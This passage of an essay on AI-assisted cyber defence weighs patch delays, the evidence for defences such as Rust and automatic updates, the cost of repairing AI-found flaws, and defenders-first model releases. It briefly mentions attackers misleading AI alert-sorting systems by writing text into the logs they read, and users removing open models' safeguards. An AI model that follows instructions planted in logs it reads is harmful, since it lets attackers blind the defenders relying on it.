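Giving operators the models would solve only part of the problem. A water utility that found a flaw in its controllers' firmware could not repair it, because only the maker has the source code and can issue an update. An ordinary model is probably good enough to help the utility find forgotten remote connections and default passwords, the weaknesses that the Siemens attackers relied on. To repair old firmware, the makers would need to have the strongest models and be willing to fix products they stopped selling years ago.

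## Which defences should come first?

A hospital, a browser maker and a volunteer who maintains a small code library all have more security work than time. A simple rule is to spend the next hour on whatever most reduces the number of days that attackers can use an open flaw. Each of those days matters more if many machines have the flaw, if attackers are likely to use it, or if a break-in would do great harm. CISA's four questions are a rough way to judge how much each day matters.

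### Two cases

If attackers have a working exploit one day after a maker publishes a fix, and owners take 100 days to install the fix, each system is open to attack for 99 days. Installing the fix in half the time cuts this to 49 days. Finding the flaw sooner would not shorten this period, because the maker would publish the fix sooner and the 99 days would just start earlier. Making exploits harder to write would also help little, since doubling the attackers' time to two days would still leave systems open for 98 days.

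The answer is different for a flaw that attackers already use in secret. Suppose the maker takes 300 days to find it, close to the 312-day average that Bilge and Dumitras measured for secret attacks. If the maker then needs 30 days to write a fix and owners again need 100 days to install it, attackers can use the flaw for 430 days.

| Change | Flaw first revealed by its fix | Flaw attackers already use |
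|---|---|---|
| No change | 99 days | 430 days |
| Owners install in half the time | 49 days | 380 days |
| The maker finds the flaw in half the time | 99 days | 280 days |
| The maker writes the fix in half the time | 99 days | 415 days |
| Attackers can reach only half the machines | equivalent to 49.5 days | equivalent to 215 days |

Finding flaws faster helps more against secret flaws than writing or installing patches faster. Limiting what attackers can reach works well against both secret and publicly known flaws.

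A software maker can't tell which of its hidden flaws attackers hold. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, note that a flaw's age is no evidence that nobody knew about it, since private exploit writers have searched the same mature programs for more than twenty years. The maker therefore has to fix many flaws to be sure of closing the few that matter, and each fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw it closes.

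Suppose a maker finds 100 flaws, one of which attackers already hold, and finds that one 300 days sooner than it otherwise would have. The other 99 fixes each leave systems open for 99 days, or 9,801 days in total, if attackers write an exploit for every one. In practice, Pesoli and colleagues cite VulnCheck's finding that by the end of 2025 attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws published that year. At 1%, the new exposure is 98 days and the search is clearly worthwhile. At 3% the gain disappears, and above 3% the search does harm. If owners installed fixes in 14 days, searching would be worthwhile until attackers used about 23% of the flaws.

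This calculation understates the value of searching because it leaves out the flaws among the 99 that attackers would later have found themselves. But it shows why a better search tool helps a software maker less when its customers update slowly.

### Evidence for the main defences

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed defences. They called it strong only if someone had measured a security benefit in large-scale use, the benefit had been confirmed by others or had lasted several years, and the evidence did not rest on a seller's word alone. One defence had strong evidence. Six had moderate evidence, meaning a measured result on real software that did not come only from a seller, and eight had weak evidence. The table shows eight of the 15 defences.

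| Defence | Best result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe programming languages | Memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's flaws in 2019 to under 20% in 2025 | Strong |
| Automatic updates | Half of vulnerable computers had the fix after 27 days, against 41 with manual updates | Moderate |
| Makers searching their own code | Three makers shipped many times more fixes | Moderate |
| AI-written patches with human review | Maintainers accepted 69% of one program's patches | Moderate |
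| Removing unneeded code | Engineers removed 50% to 85% of the kernel code that attackers could reach | Moderate |
| Compartments | Reports of one type of Chrome flaw fell from nine to two in six months | Moderate |
| Isolating equipment that gets no updates | No measured result | Weak |
| Restricting access to strong models | No measured effect on misuse | Weak |

Lbath and colleagues found no study that tested any of the 15 against attackers using AI. The nearest evidence comes from browsers. Mozilla's agents repeatedly tried an escape route that an earlier design change had closed, and GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox but failed against Chrome. Both cases favour defences that block an attack outright. Defences that only make an attack tedious will probably be less effective, because tedium doesn't deter an agent.

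*Automatic updates* directly shorten the 100 days in the first case. In the table, if an exploit appears after one day, they cut the median computer's exposure by only about a third, from 40 days to 26. These numbers come from an older study of ordinary desktop programs, and weekly releases and updates without restarts should now do better. Programs also contain other people's code, which a project has to update too. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, projects accepted 65% of automatic security updates to such code, and only 3% of the updates stopped the program from building. These results support their advice to merge such updates by default once they pass the project's tests.

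Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft all shipped many more fixes after searching their own code with AI, though nobody knows how many flaws remain. A software maker that searches its own code can also fix what it finds, whereas maintainers who receive bulk reports from outside leave most of them unfixed.

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a campaign in which the company used AI to find and fix flaws in its own systems. More than 250 people took part. Agents wrote all the patches, and people reviewed the important changes. The agents also merged duplicate findings, which made up 37% of the total, and tried to reproduce each flaw in a running copy of the system. They succeeded with 19.5% of findings. After that test, the false-positive rate was 0.81%.

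OpenAI later reversed 0.53% of the fixes. In Li and Paxson's older figures, nearly 5% of human security fixes damaged the program. But engineers reverse a fix when it causes visible trouble, so the reversal rate can miss fixes that leave a flaw partly open. OpenAI also discovered that some patches its engineers had approved had not reached all of its machines, which shows that even a company that writes its own fixes can have a patch gap.

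Checking patches automatically is harder than writing them. In one benchmark, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reader on 85% of fixes, so humans still need to review patches. But writing patches no longer requires a restricted model. On another benchmark, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80% of real flaws, compared with 81% to 84% for two OpenAI models.

*Memory-safe languages.* Languages such as Rust prevent most memory mistakes by checking the code before it runs. Android's number of memory flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so their falling share of the total isn't only because other flaws became more common.

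Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, estimates that Google's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory flaws per million lines. In roughly five million lines of Rust, the Android team had found one, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, a rough estimate because it is based on a single flaw. Even if another four or five had gone undetected, the Rust code would still have had about 900 times fewer flaws per line. Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to search it. Android's memory allocator, the component that hands out memory to programs, would have made the one known flaw impossible to exploit.

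Rust also saved Google work. Engineers spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. By the priority rule, writing new code in Rust is a very good use of effort, because it prevents the flaws that agents find most easily and costs the maker little or nothing. Rust helps much less with old code. According to Lbath and colleagues, AI models have translated only programs of a few thousand lines from C to safe Rust, while the Linux kernel has 40 million. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent logic flaws such as missing permission checks.

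One defence is to remove old code, which is often possible. Most computers use only a small part of the Linux kernel, and researchers have built versions that leave out what a given machine doesn't need. More recently, Anthropic used a language model on OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, to remove a fifth of the code that a stranger can reach before logging in. The drawback is that someone may still need a removed feature.

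Compartments divide a system so that breaking into one part does not give an attacker the rest. Chrome's Site Isolation runs each website in a separate process, so a malicious page that takes over its process can't easily read data from a bank's page. By its designers' count, it would have covered 94 flaws reported between 2014 and 2018. The fall from nine such reports to two is encouraging, but the numbers are small enough that chance could explain it.

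A related defence is to detect attacks sooner, which would shorten the 300 days in the second case. Results so far are mixed. Microsoft reports that 80% of the alerts from its AI detection system were correct over 120 days. In another test, an AI system for sorting alerts missed at least 40.4% of the real attacks in one scenario. Attackers can also mislead such a system by writing text into the logs it reads.

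Based on these results, an organisation that mostly runs other people's software should first automate updates, starting with the exposed machines that take longest to patch, and isolate machines it cannot update. A software maker should first release fixes quickly, then search its most exposed code for flaws, but only as fast as it can fix what it finds. It should write new code in a memory-safe language from the start, because every year of delay adds flaws that somebody will have to find later.

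### Paying for repair

Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI has moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to repairing them. They divide the cost of a search into several parts: C_G for generating possible flaws, C_V for checking them, C_R for preparing a fix with tests, and C_T for the maintainer's work in reviewing and releasing it. If a search produces N reports and a share π are real security flaws, each accepted flaw costs

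(C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N × π)

Cheaper models directly reduce the cost of searching for flaws, but not the cost of checking the reports. Pesoli and colleagues use an early search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 as an example. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports and 22 of them were security flaws, so Mozilla read about five reports for each security flaw. Anthropic did not publish the cost of the search. Pesoli and colleagues assume $5,000 to $20,000 for the model and half an hour to two hours of checking per report, at $100 to $250 an hour.

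At the midpoints of those ranges, the model costs about $570 per real flaw and checking costs about $1,110. Ten hours of an engineer's time to write and release each fix would add $1,750. Making the model free would reduce the total by only 17%.

Pesoli and colleagues therefore propose judging a programme by its accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. On the same assumptions, a maintainer who receives unchecked reports spends about 16 hours on each fix, and so can complete about six fixes in 100 hours. If the finder checks the reports and supplies a tested patch that takes three hours to review, the maintainer can complete 33 in the same time. By the priority rule, paying someone to prepare the patch would help this project more than another search.

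In their view, companies that depend on open-source software should pay for this preparation before they report anything. Patch the Planet works partly this way. OpenAI says security engineers review the findings before maintainers see them and help to write the patches and tests. It also says that more than 30 projects, including curl and Python, had agreed to take part by June. But by November maintainers had fixed the flaws in only 24% of its reports, so prepared reports can still pile up.

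Most of the money has gone elsewhere. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model credits to Project Glasswing and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* The credits can be used to write patches as well as to search for flaws, but they can't pay volunteers for their time. At the $150,000 salary that Ablon and Bogart assumed, $4 million would employ about 27 people for a year.

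The case for a repair bottleneck is stronger for volunteer projects than for large companies. The Glasswing firms apparently kept up with repairs to the flaws they disclosed. Pesoli and colleagues also relied on public reports, mostly from well-funded organisations that had successes to announce.

One recommendation is that both large and small projects do more to correct recurring mistakes everywhere in a program at once. For example, an engineer might replace every unsafe call to an outdated function without first proving that an attacker could exploit each one. This work suits maintainers better than attackers because maintainers have the tests and the authority to change the code.

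### Should defenders get the strongest models first?

The case for giving defenders a strong model first is that open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to catch up, which AISI describes as a short window to prepare. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, makes the same case in *The Defender's Window*. He argues that getting capable AI to defenders matters more than which product they choose, and that older measures such as isolating networks will matter more than ever.

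The length of the lead matters less than whether fixes reach users before it ends. If a maker needs 90 days to write a fix and its customers need 100 to install it, each flaw takes 190 days to close. A four-month lead is then too short to close any flaw, and a seven-month lead is enough only for those found in the first three weeks. If writing the fix takes 30 days and installing it takes 14, a four-month lead is enough to close every flaw found in the first two and a half months.

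*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes tying a defenders-first release to milestones. Before wider release, defenders should have tested patches, the early release should have covered the open-source code that others rely on, and organisations that cannot ship fixes alone should have received help. Milestones are harder to announce than a date, but a date can pass before the fixes are installed.

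Another objection is that holding back one model does little when other companies are close behind. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites AISI's test of a second company's model, published on 30 April, about three weeks after Project Glasswing began. That model solved 71.4% of expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The paper accepts that restrictions buy time on particular products, but argues they achieve less for policy as a whole.

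However, the paper also reports that a system built without the restricted model found all nine of its test flaws when the researchers supplied expert guidance, and none on its own. An ordinary attacker who lacks both a frontier model and that expertise may therefore gain little. This protection lasts only until someone publishes a good set-up or a stronger open model comes out.

Early access also leaves out some companies and researchers. Anthropic's rules exclude companies controlled from China and Russia, so Chinese makers of routers and cameras can't use the best tools to find flaws in their products. People all over the world use these devices, and criminals take over many of them to attack others, so the flaws are a danger well beyond China. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview either. Pesoli and colleagues add that when only a few firms can run a model, outsiders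 can't tell whether it has reduced the total work or only built up a private backlog.

OpenAI has tried a middle course called Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks the identity of people who want help with risky security work. Pesoli and colleagues report that it has grown to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It gives small firms and lone researchers a way to get access, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether identity checks reduce misuse.

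Developers who release a model's weights openly don't have to decide who deserves access. AISI notes that an organisation can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data to the developer or risking that the model will be withdrawn. This may be the only option for a hospital or defence contractor that can't send its code to an outside company. But the developer can't recall an open model, and users can remove its safeguards. Open release helps attackers with little funding as well as defenders, and attackers don't have to wait for anyone to install a patch.

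A lead of a few months is still useful, but the first recipients of Mythos Preview were not always the ones who needed it most. Browser makers can send fixes to most of their users within days, so they could benefit from even a short lead. The makers of industrial controllers and medical devices need far longer because their customers update once a year or less. Giving those makers the next strong model at the same time as the browser companies, along with engineers to help write the fixes, would remove more days of exposure than giving the browser companies another month alone with it.
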